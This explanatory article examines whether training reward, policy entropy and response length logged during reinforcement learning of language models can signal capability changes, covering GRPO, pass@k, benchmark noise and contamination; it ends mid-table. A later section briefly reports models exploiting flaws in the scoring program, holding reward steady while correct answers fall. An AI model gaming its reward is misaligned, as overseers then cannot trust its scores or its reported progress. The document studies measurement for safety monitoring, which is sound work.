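# Training reward, policy entropy and response length as signs of capability change in language-model reinforcement learning

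## What a reinforcement-learning run records at every step

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which software samples responses from the model, scores them, and changes the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check that a computer can run, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running generated code against unit tests. Most published experiments use mathematics and programming because such checks are plentiful in those fields.

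An RLVR run repeats one cycle for hundreds or thousands of steps, and at every step the training software writes a row of numbers to a log. Nearly every log includes the average score of the responses (the training reward), a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token (the policy entropy) and the average number of tokens per response (the response length). Collecting these numbers takes almost no extra compute. Testing the model on problems outside the training set takes much more, so developers do it only occasionally. It would be useful if they could tell from these three numbers that the model's abilities have changed or are about to change.

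### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, and the model samples several responses, called rollouts, to each one. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 128 mathematics problems per step with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 in all. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192. A reasoning model's rollout contains a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, followed by an answer.

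A checking program then scores every rollout. Zhang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while Yu and colleagues gave 1 and −1.

The raw score is a poor guide for changing the weights, because a right answer to an easy problem carries little information about which way of answering works better. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which has become a standard choice for RLVR, therefore compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage:

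$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. In a group of eight with two right answers, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25. Two scores are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the average squared deviation is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in every group add up to zero.

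The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, which papers often leave unstated. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate varies with both this convention and the group size. If the software divides the sum of the squared deviations by seven instead of eight, the same group yields +1.62 and −0.54.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. Leaving out some refinements, the optimiser then moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

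$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model assigns to rollout $o_i$ given the prompt $q$. Tokens from the two right rollouts become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens from the six wrong ones become less probable. Among the refinements, a clipping rule cuts off the gradient once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the favoured direction, and the original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. The changed model then generates the rollouts for the next batch.

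Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarer outcomes advantages that are larger in absolute value. With one right answer out of eight, the success gets +2.65; with four out of eight, each success gets only +1.00. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But if all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal. (A small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.) Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with all answers right kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts contributed anything. Their system discards all-right and all-wrong groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch.

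In GRPO, the loss, which is the quantity the optimiser minimises, does not reliably show progress. The advantage formula subtracts each group's average score, so a model that solves 60% of its problems and a model that solves 30% both have advantages that average zero. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay warns that the GRPO loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run. People therefore watch other numbers.

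### The three numbers and where they come from

Training reward is the plain average of the scores, before the group comparison removes the level. With $N$ rollouts in a step,

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

and with scores of 1 and 0 this is simply the model's accuracy on that step's prompts. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the aim of the whole procedure as maximising the expected reward over the training distribution, so the logged average is a sample estimate of exactly what the run optimises. The software needs every score to compute the advantages, and the average comes for nothing.

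The scale of the logged reward is a matter of convention. If a quarter of the answers in a step are right, the logged reward is 0.25 under 1/0 scoring and −0.5 under Yu and colleagues' scoring, but the advantages and the update are identical. Some runs also combine several rewards. In Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, correctness has a weight of 0.8 and adherence to the required format 0.2, so the reward curve can rise from 0 to 0.2 without a single right answer.

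The curve also fluctuates even when the model isn't changing, because each step draws different prompts. With 128 prompts, eight rollouts each, and an accuracy around one half, the standard error of the average is between 1.6 and 4.4 percentage points. It reaches 4.4 if the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong, because then eight attempts at a problem are no more informative than one.

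Policy entropy starts from the probabilities at a single position. If the model assigns probability $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ to token $a$ after the text so far, $s_t$, the entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose only two tokens have any probability at all. A 50/50 split gives 0.69 nats, a 90/10 split gives 0.33 and a 99/1 split gives 0.06. Certainty gives zero. The policy entropy is the average of these values over the tokens of the model's own rollouts.

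The same average entropy can describe very different policies. A policy entropy of 0.07 could mean that the model is about 98.7% sure of every token, or that nine tokens in ten are certain and the tenth is split evenly between two options. The second case leaves far more room for rollouts to differ from one another. Papers also calculate the average differently. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response and then across responses, whereas *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) sums over all tokens of all responses before dividing, which gives long responses more weight. For example, if one response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 0.1, averaging by response gives 0.30 and pooling the tokens gives 0.14. Comparing entropy values between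 two papers is therefore risky, but following one run over time under one convention is fine as long as response lengths don't shift much.

To compute the gradient, the software already has to work out the model's probabilities over the full vocabulary at each position of each rollout, and the policy entropy is one more sum over those probabilities. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that entropy estimated on training data generalises well to unseen data such as test sets, though this does not show whether entropy tracks accuracy on those sets. Practitioners call a fall in entropy to near zero "entropy collapse". Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly in their first GRPO runs, and the responses within some groups became nearly identical.

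Response length is a count of tokens, averaged over the rollouts:

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |o_i|$$

The published curve for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, made response length a well-known measurement. The sampling program can record the token count as soon as a rollout ends. But every run caps generation, at 20,480 tokens in Yu and colleagues' case, and the cap can make the average misleading. If nine rollouts in ten stop by themselves after 1,000 tokens and the tenth reaches the cap, the average is 2,948 tokens, a length that no rollout has. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for the GRPO code in a popular training library, therefore lists several length measurements: the mean, the minimum and maximum, the mean among responses that ended by themselves, and the share that hit the cap.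 It also lists the training reward, the entropy, and the fraction of samples in groups where every response got the same reward.

### What a full evaluation requires

The log covers the training prompts under training conditions. Measuring held-out performance, meaning accuracy on problems that the run never trains on, requires a separate job. The job loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), fixes the problems and the sampling settings, and generates and scores responses enough times to average out luck. Yu and colleagues tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with 30 problems, and ran the full set 32 times, producing 960 responses.

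Generating 960 responses adds about an eighth to the generation in their training step of 8,192 rollouts, but nearly a whole extra step in a run the size of Zhang and colleagues'. Compute is therefore a weak reason not to evaluate one small benchmark at every step of a large run, and a much stronger reason not to run a broad evaluation that often. Skywork AI tested its finished model on 16 benchmarks, with up to 16,384 tokens per response and results averaged over five runs of each, which nobody does at every step.

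Tests for dangerous capabilities are even harder to run between steps, since some of them involve giving a model tools and a target to attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes the isolation it now requires for workloads that run model-generated code, and reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A significant number of workloads on its Astra models were still paused at the time because they did not yet meet the new standard.

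The same statement, of 18 August 2026, illustrates why a developer would want early notice. Astra was still in development when OpenAI concluded, on 7 August, that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale. There had also been a separate security incident, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, commits a developer to evaluating hazardous capabilities during development as well as before and after deployment. Such a policy leaves open when to evaluate during development, and a number already logged at every step would be a convenient basis for the timing.

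### Three uses of a signal

People who monitor reward, entropy or length may do so for quite different purposes, and evidence that a signal serves one purpose is weak evidence that it serves another.

The least demanding use of these numbers is noticing that a run is failing. The engineer only needs to spot a departure from the usual pattern, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, lists symptoms with a first check for each. For entropy that collapses and then explodes, for example, the check is to look at entropy, the spread of the rewards and response length together. Yu and colleagues associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. The numbers recorded at every step aren't always enough, even for this use. One of Verma's symptoms is "reward up, eval down", which nobody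 can see without an evaluation, and Yu and colleagues judge whether an experiment is deteriorating from response length and validation accuracy together.

Estimating current performance is harder. It requires a relation between the signal and held-out accuracy that is stable enough for the signal to replace a test. Skywork AI reports such a relation for entropy measured only at the critical tokens where a stretch of reasoning begins, and uses it to pick good checkpoints during training. Picking a checkpoint only requires the signal to rank the candidates correctly, but estimating whether accuracy is 40% or 50% also requires a calibrated scale, and a scale from one run may not fit the next. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the final training reward, the most obvious signal to use, often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting.

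Anticipating a capability jump is the most important use of these signals for safety, and also the one for which a strong correlation is most misleading. A capability jump is a rise in held-out performance over a short stretch of training that is larger than both measurement noise and the rise predicted by the earlier trend. If accuracy goes from 30% to 50% between steps 400 and 450, a signal that moves over those same 50 steps can save the developer an evaluation, but it gives no warning. A signal that moves at step 350 leaves time to schedule tests or tighten security. To be worth acting on, it must also not move in the same way when no jump follows. Two curves that both drift upwards over a run will correlate whether or not one moves before the other, so a high correlation over the whole run doesn't show that the signal moves first.

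Reward, entropy and response length can also be harder to use as signs of a dangerous capability, because the software computes all three on the training prompts. If those prompts are mathematics problems, the log contains no attempts to break into a computer. The three numbers could then give early notice of a change in hacking ability only indirectly, through whatever the model's progress in mathematics has in common with its progress in hacking.

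## Measuring capability well enough to check a signal against it

Checking whether a signal predicted a capability jump requires a curve of held-out performance accurate enough to show that the jump happened and roughly when. Tests often use thirty competition problems, which is rarely enough.

### Which problems to test on

Held-out problems can be closely related to the training problems or unrelated to them, so a developer should test on at least three sets and keep the scores separate.

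One test set should hold problems like the training problems, ideally from the same source. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, split a set of olympiad-style problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing. A model that does much better on the training problems than on the test problems has learned something specific to the training problems, such as their answers. A second test set should hold harder problems of the same kind. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three small models on the school word problems in GSM8K and tested them on competition mathematics, including the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A third test set should come from other domains. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting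 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model only on mathematics and also tested it on programming and on following instructions.

The same training can have very different effects on different benchmarks, which an average over all of them would hide. With 16 rollouts per prompt, Ghosh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model rose from 25.6% to 30.8% on variations of the school problems but still solved none of the AIME problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, rose from 1.3% to 6.2% on the AIME.

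The usual labels, "in-domain" and "out-of-domain", don't help much because papers use them differently. Yue and colleagues call MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, out-of-domain because their training problems came from elsewhere, while Jin and colleagues call it in-domain because it is mathematics. To know what a signal tracked, a reader has to look at the problems themselves.

### Average accuracy and pass@k

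A model's answer to a problem varies from one attempt to the next, so each problem has a success rate $p$ between 0 and 1. Avg@k estimates the average of these rates by giving the model $k$ attempts at each problem and counting the share that are right. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and for a single problem its expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

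Making exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses the standard alternative. The evaluator draws a larger number of attempts $n$, counts the $c$ that are right, and works out how often a random subset of $k$ would contain at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

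With 2 right answers in 256 attempts, pass@64 comes to 0.44. The same 256 attempts also give pass@1, pass@4 and so on.

Avg@k and pass@k can move in opposite directions during training. If a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, its avg@64 is about 20% and its pass@64 is practically 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 80% on five of the problems and drops it to zero on the other five, avg@64 doubles to about 40% and pass@64 falls by half to about 50%.

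Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in real runs. In one run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the trained model had more problems than the original with success rates near 100% or at exactly zero, and fewer at 10% or 20%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps, though pass@1 kept improving.

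In Zhou's explanation, if a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no right answer 92% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the update does nothing to preserve the rare successful approach. Updates from other prompts change the same weights and can make that approach so improbable that no later group samples it. Zhou's mathematical model is idealised, but he also tested the idea by holding the language model close to its original behaviour on prompts where the original got nothing right in eight attempts. This improved both pass@1 and large-$k$ coverage over ordinary GRPO.

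Pass@k does not always fall during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that the pass@k curves of the original and trained models converge as $k$ grows towards 256. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. The effect also depends on the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

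Guessing can also distort pass@k. After Ghosh and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, its pass@1 on the science part of MMLU, a test with four options per question, rose from 40.1% to 41.6%, while its pass@5 fell from 68.8% to 63.6%. The model may have begun to vary its answers less rather than lost coverage, since blind guessing would score 76% on pass@5. For mathematics, where a lucky guess is harder, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. They checked 25 such problems for each model, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

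A signal therefore needs checking against both avg@k and pass@k. Avg@k is the natural counterpart of the training reward and describes what a user can expect from one attempt. Pass@k matters more when someone can try many times and recognise a success, as a person attacking a computer system usually can.

### How many problems

A score from a finite test has two sources of error. The model might have been lucky on the attempts it made, and the test might happen to contain problems that suit it. For $n$ problems with $k$ attempts each, the variance of the average score is

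$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the success rate differs between problems. More attempts shrink only the right-hand term.

With 30 problems and one attempt at each, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts at each problem, the noise from sampling the 1,920 responses is at most 1.1 points. More attempts don't reduce the error from the choice of problems, however. If the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the standard deviation of the success rate across problems is 0.4, and the choice of problems contributes $0.4/\sqrt{30}$, or 7.3 points.

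Those 7.3 points cancel out if the claim is only that a checkpoint does better on these 30 problems than the last one did, because both checkpoints faced the same problems. The choice of problems still matters if the claim is that the model has got better at competition mathematics. For example, if three of the 30 problems go from never solved to always solved and nothing else changes, accuracy rises by exactly 10 points, and 64 attempts per problem will measure that rise very precisely. But the rise rests on three problems, and as an estimate of improvement in competition mathematics generally, it has a standard error of about 5.5 points.

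The number of problems needed to detect a gain follows from the usual power calculation, which Verma recommends working out before making any claim:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.5 near 50% accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a 3-point gain, $n$ is about 4,400 independent problems per checkpoint.

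| Problems per checkpoint, one attempt each | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 36 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 4,400 | 0.75 points | 3.0 points |

Few benchmarks have 4,400 problems, but reusing the same problems at every checkpoint lowers the number needed. If only 20% of the problems switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, about 1,700 are enough. This requires comparing the checkpoints problem by problem, for instance with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where their results differ. A developer who only needs a claim about one fixed set of 500 problems can also make nine attempts at each, for 4,500 responses in total.

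Verma ran into the small-sample problem while training an agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. He chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions per benchmark. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and checkpoints with similar scores changed order. The best of his five versions of the training method remained the best. With 36 questions, the 95% interval around a score near 50% is 16 points either way, so changes in order among close checkpoints are expected. The drops in score are also typical when the top checkpoint is chosen from noisy scores, since luck has usually raised its score.

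Even with 500 questions per benchmark, two evaluations of Verma's best version gave different overall accuracies, 30.8% in the first and 23.1% in the later one. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. Verma has not found the cause but suspects a difference in the question files, the answer checking, the checkpoint or the search tool.

### Changes in the score without changes in the model

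A limit on response length can distort accuracy scores, and this is the easiest of these problems to overlook. When a reasoning model reaches the limit before it gives its answer, the scoring program marks the response wrong. Suppose a model is right in 60% of the responses it finishes. If 20% of its responses hit the limit, it scores 48%, and if later in training only 5% do, it scores 57%. Its score rises nine points although its reasoning is no better. Because response length would change at the same time, it would look like a good predictor of ability. Recording the share of cut-off responses at each evaluation reveals the distortion, and raising the limit until that share is negligible removes it.

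Answer extraction is another source of error. A lenient rule that takes the last number in a response will sometimes credit a wrong solution, and a strict rule that requires a particular format will reject some right answers. Models often learn the format early in training, so scores under strict extraction can rise sharply, mostly because more answers are in the required format. In one of Verma's evaluations, a 512-token limit and a lenient extraction rule made a trained model look broken. With a 2,048-token limit, strict extraction and no separate reasoning phase, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the original model. He changed all three settings together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

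The way the software picks tokens can reverse a result. On the 2024 AIME, Verma's 14-billion-parameter model improved with training from 10.0% to 26.7% (three problems to eight) when the software always took the most probable token. With the reasoning phase switched on, the original model scored 45.8% and the trained one 22.2%.

Test problems in the pre-training data are harder to deal with, because no setting removes them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem and let them continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from a family of open Alibaba models that many RLVR experiments use, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025,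 after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

The AIME results show the same difference between older and newer problems. Given 60% of the text, the Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, the next generation. A score of zero on this test rules out word-for-word recall, but the model may still have seen a paraphrase or a worked solution.

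Contamination can distort the measured change over a run, even if every checkpoint is tested on the same problems, because training can change how readily a model recalls what it has seen. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but not on arithmetic problems they had newly generated. The prompt format also inflated the apparent gain from training. The standard chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the gain only brought the score back to what the same model had reached without the format. An evaluator should therefore test the untrained model with and without the format before attributing a gain to training.

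Contamination affects much of the evidence on training signals. Jin and colleagues, for instance, measured how entropy relates to performance in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using benchmarks that include MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 models, but they found the same crossing of the pass@k curves with Llama3.1-8B, so contamination can't fully explain the crossing. Generated problems avoid contamination entirely, but they test only what a generator can produce, which for Wu and colleagues was long arithmetic. For competition mathematics, the best option is an exam more recent than the model's training data.

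### Telling a jump from noise

Suppose a run is evaluated every 50 steps for 1,000 steps, on 500 problems with one attempt each. The standard error of each score near 50% is at most 2.2 points, so a rise of 6.2 points between two checkpoints chosen in advance would be significant at the usual 5% level. But 20 checkpoints contain 19 neighbouring pairs, and even if the model never improved, roughly four runs in ten would show a rise that large in at least one pair.

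A change-point test allows for the search. Let $y_t$ be the score at checkpoint $t$. The analyst fits a smooth trend $f(t)$ to the whole curve and then fits the same trend with an added step of height $c$ at some checkpoint $\tau$:

$$y_t = f(t) + c\cdot\mathbf{1}[t\ge\tau] + \text{noise}$$

The analyst tries every possible step location $\tau$, leaving a few checkpoints on each side, and records the largest improvement in fit. To see how large an improvement chance alone would produce, the analyst simulates a thousand curves with the fitted trend and realistic noise but no step, and repeats the search on each. If fewer than 50 of the simulated curves show an improvement at least as large as the real curve's, the jump is significant at the 5% level.

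This test detects lasting jumps well because it uses all the checkpoints before and after the step. With five checkpoints on each side and no trend to subtract, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 points for a single pair to 1.4. The simulated noise has to include the model's actual variation between checkpoints as well as sampling error, or the test will detect too many jumps.

The choice of trend also affects whether a jump appears. In Ghosh and colleagues' runs on GSM8K, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, with most of the gain in about the first 500 steps. A straight line fits that shape badly, so adding a step would improve the fit even though nothing sudden had happened. A curve that flattens out is a safer default. The analyst should also choose the held-out set and the measure before looking at the results. Three sets and two measures give six curves, and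 testing each at the 5% level would give a 26% chance of at least one false jump if their errors were independent.

A jump that passes is real for that run, but it might not appear in a run with a different random seed. Ghosh and colleagues trained each model twice, and for one model, at a group size of 16, the two runs ended almost eight points apart on a benchmark of 2,400 problems. Sampling error on a benchmark that large is below one point, so the difference came from the training itself. Verma estimates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, showing that one training method is 3 points better than another takes 44 runs of each. Confirming a large jump takes far fewer, but showing that a signal and a jump go together still takes at least a handful of seeds.

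The analyst should test each seed's curve separately and compare the steps at which they jump, because averaging the curves can hide the jumps. If five runs each jump by 20 points, at steps 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600, their average rises by 4 points at each of those steps and looks gradual.

Even when a jump in capability is clear, its timing is uncertain. If evaluations are 50 steps apart, a signal that moved 30 steps before the jump looks the same as one that moved with it. To test whether a signal gives early warning, a developer can save checkpoints more often than they run evaluations, find the jump in the regular evaluations, and then evaluate the saved checkpoints around it.

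## Reading the training reward

Of the three logged numbers, only the training reward measures correctness, so it is the natural one to compare with a held-out curve first. It rises in most runs, but it is an average over the training problems, and its scoring rules may include things besides correctness. Either the problems or the scoring rules can move the curve while the model's ability stays the same.

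### What the average contains

The prompts in a batch differ in difficulty. If prompts of type $d$ make up a share $w_d$ of the batch, and the model gets a share $p_d$ of its attempts at them right, then with 1/0 scoring the logged reward is

$$\bar r = \sum_d w_d\,p_d$$

The change from one step to a later one splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar r = \sum_d w_d^{\text{old}}\,\Delta p_d + \sum_d \Delta w_d\,p_d^{\text{new}}$$

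The left-hand sum is the change in the model's success on the training problems, and the right-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of problems. The log shows only the total. For example, suppose a developer shifts the batches towards hard problems while the model is improving:

| | Easy problems: share of batch | Easy: success | Hard problems: share of batch | Hard: success | Logged reward |
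|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.58 |
| Step 200 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.44 |

Although the model got 10 points better at both kinds of problem, its reward fell by 0.14. The reward would have risen to 0.68 on the old mix, but the harder mix lowered it by 0.24. A developer who switched from the harder mix to the easier one would raise the step-100 model's reward from 0.34 to 0.58 without teaching it anything.

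Filtering like that in *DAPO* changes the mix of prompts during training, because it keeps only prompts with both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model always solves 50% of the prompts, solves another 30% half the time and never solves the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 65%, but its average on the prompts the filter keeps is 50%. If training moves those shares to 70%, 20% and 10%, accuracy rises to 80%, but the average on the kept prompts is still 50%. If the logging code averages reward after filtering, the curve can therefore stay flat even when accuracy rises substantially.

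Extra terms in the reward also move the curve. Skywork AI weights correctness at 0.8 and format at 0.2, so a model that goes from following the format half the time to following it every time raises the logged reward by 0.1, as much as a 12.5-point gain in accuracy would. In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, a response earns the correctness reward if either a fixed rule or a language-model judge accepts the answer. If the judge is more lenient than the marking on the held-out test, training accuracy will look too high.

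A length penalty can also change the average reward without any change in accuracy. *DAPO* adds a penalty to the usual score of 1 or −1. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at the cap of 20,480, so a right answer that takes 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 and a wrong one that reaches the cap earns −2. If 10% of the rollouts stop hitting the cap and instead give wrong answers within 16,384 tokens, the average rises by 0.1, as much as it would from a 5-point gain in accuracy.

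All of these effects are easy to remove, because the software has every score before it filters or adds anything. It can log plain accuracy over all sampled prompts, separately for each source or difficulty level, which shows the model's success without the effect of the prompt mix. Few published reward curves include this breakdown, so a reader usually has to find out what went into the average before comparing it with anything.

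### Reward that runs ahead of held-out accuracy

During the first pass through the data, plain accuracy on the training problems is a good estimate of held-out accuracy on problems of the same kind, because the software scores each batch before it updates the model on that batch. But the first pass is short. The *DAPO* dataset has about 17,000 problems, so at 512 per step one pass takes 33 steps. Without filtering, 1,000 steps would cover each problem about 30 times, with 16 rollouts each time. By then the model would have had about 480 scored attempts at every problem, and repetition may account for a good deal of its success on them.

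Jin and colleagues found a gap of this kind by changing only the number of weight updates per batch. GRPO software often samples one batch of rollouts and then updates the weights several times, using a slice of the batch each time. From the second update on, the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the *DAPO* problems with one, two or four updates per batch. More updates gave a higher training reward, but average avg@64 on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than 1%, and average pass@64 fell in mathematics and in the other domains they tested. They suspect that overfitting is the cause.

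The number of updates per batch varies a lot between published runs. Skywork AI made one, and the *DAPO* team made 16. This difference alone makes reward levels from two runs unsafe to compare, even if both train the same model on the same problems.

Within a single run, training reward can also keep rising after test scores stop improving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,209 mathematics problems. Training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores did not improve significantly after step 1,000 and then began to drop.

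*DAPO* also reports a weak link between final training reward and validation accuracy. In most of the team's experiments, the reward rose steadily whatever settings they changed, which they take as a sign that language models can reliably fit the training problems if the scoring is sound. Yet the variants of their method that they compared scored from 30% to 50% on the 2024 AIME. If the reward curves all rose in much the same way, they were little help in finding the best variant. These observations are qualitative, with no correlation coefficient, and the test has only 30 problems, but a difference of six problems over 32 repetitions is not sampling luck.

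Training reward and accuracy can differ for reasons other than overfitting. In the GSM8K runs by Ghosh and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy. The larger model's reward was also higher on evaluation problems, so memorised training problems can't explain the difference. The likelier cause is the reward itself, which they had shaped to give the models something to learn from when right answers are rare. They conclude that it is not a fully reliable stand-in for accuracy.

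On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the three models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy, but reward rose substantially over training while accuracy changed only modestly. The better agreement on ARC did not carry over to other tests. The models trained on ARC beat their untrained versions in 28 of 72 comparisons on other reasoning benchmarks, compared with 58 of 72 for the models trained on GSM8K.

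Skywork AI first trained its model on ordinary school mathematics problems, then continued from that checkpoint on competition problems. The reward kept rising throughout the competition stage, but on a fixed evaluation set, accuracy on ordinary problems fell significantly and scores on some logic and physics tasks stalled or fluctuated. Skywork AI thinks the strategies the model learned for competition problems interfered with the ones it needed for ordinary problems. The learning rate may also have contributed, since Skywork AI reports using one in the competition stage that was high enough to destabilise the model. During that stage the reward covered only competition problems, so it could not have shown the drop in accuracy on ordinary ones.

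A reward can also rise or hold steady because the model has found a flaw in the scoring program. In one run of a search agent by Verma, the reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Finding no exploitation early in training does not rule it out later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in scoring programs, points out that a model cannot exploit a flaw while it is too weak to produce the kind of answer that triggers it.

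### Accuracy that rises while the reward stays flat

Wang and colleagues also trained the same small model on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill the batch. They sampled eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. With either of the two problems they studied most closely, training accuracy reached its ceiling before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with one problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the other. At its best, the model trained on one problem averaged 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the model trained on all 1,209 problems and 17.6% before training.

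The model kept learning even though every advantage is zero when all the rollouts in a group are correct. This is probably because the training objective included an entropy bonus, which keeps the responses varied, so some presumably still fail and produce nonzero advantages. Without the bonus, the gains mostly stopped around step 150, about when training accuracy reached its ceiling. Late in training, the model's responses to the single training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed normal. Neither the gibberish nor the good test scores could be inferred from the training reward, which was nearly 100%.

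One of the problems asks for a wind speed, and the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The exact value is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 (or 12.70) in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so its reward started very low although it nearly always did the key steps correctly. Much of the rise to the ceiling consisted of learning to round the answer the way the dataset does. Wang and colleagues then replaced the label with other numbers and trained again:

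| Label that earns the reward | Did training accuracy reach its ceiling? | Best MATH-500 score |
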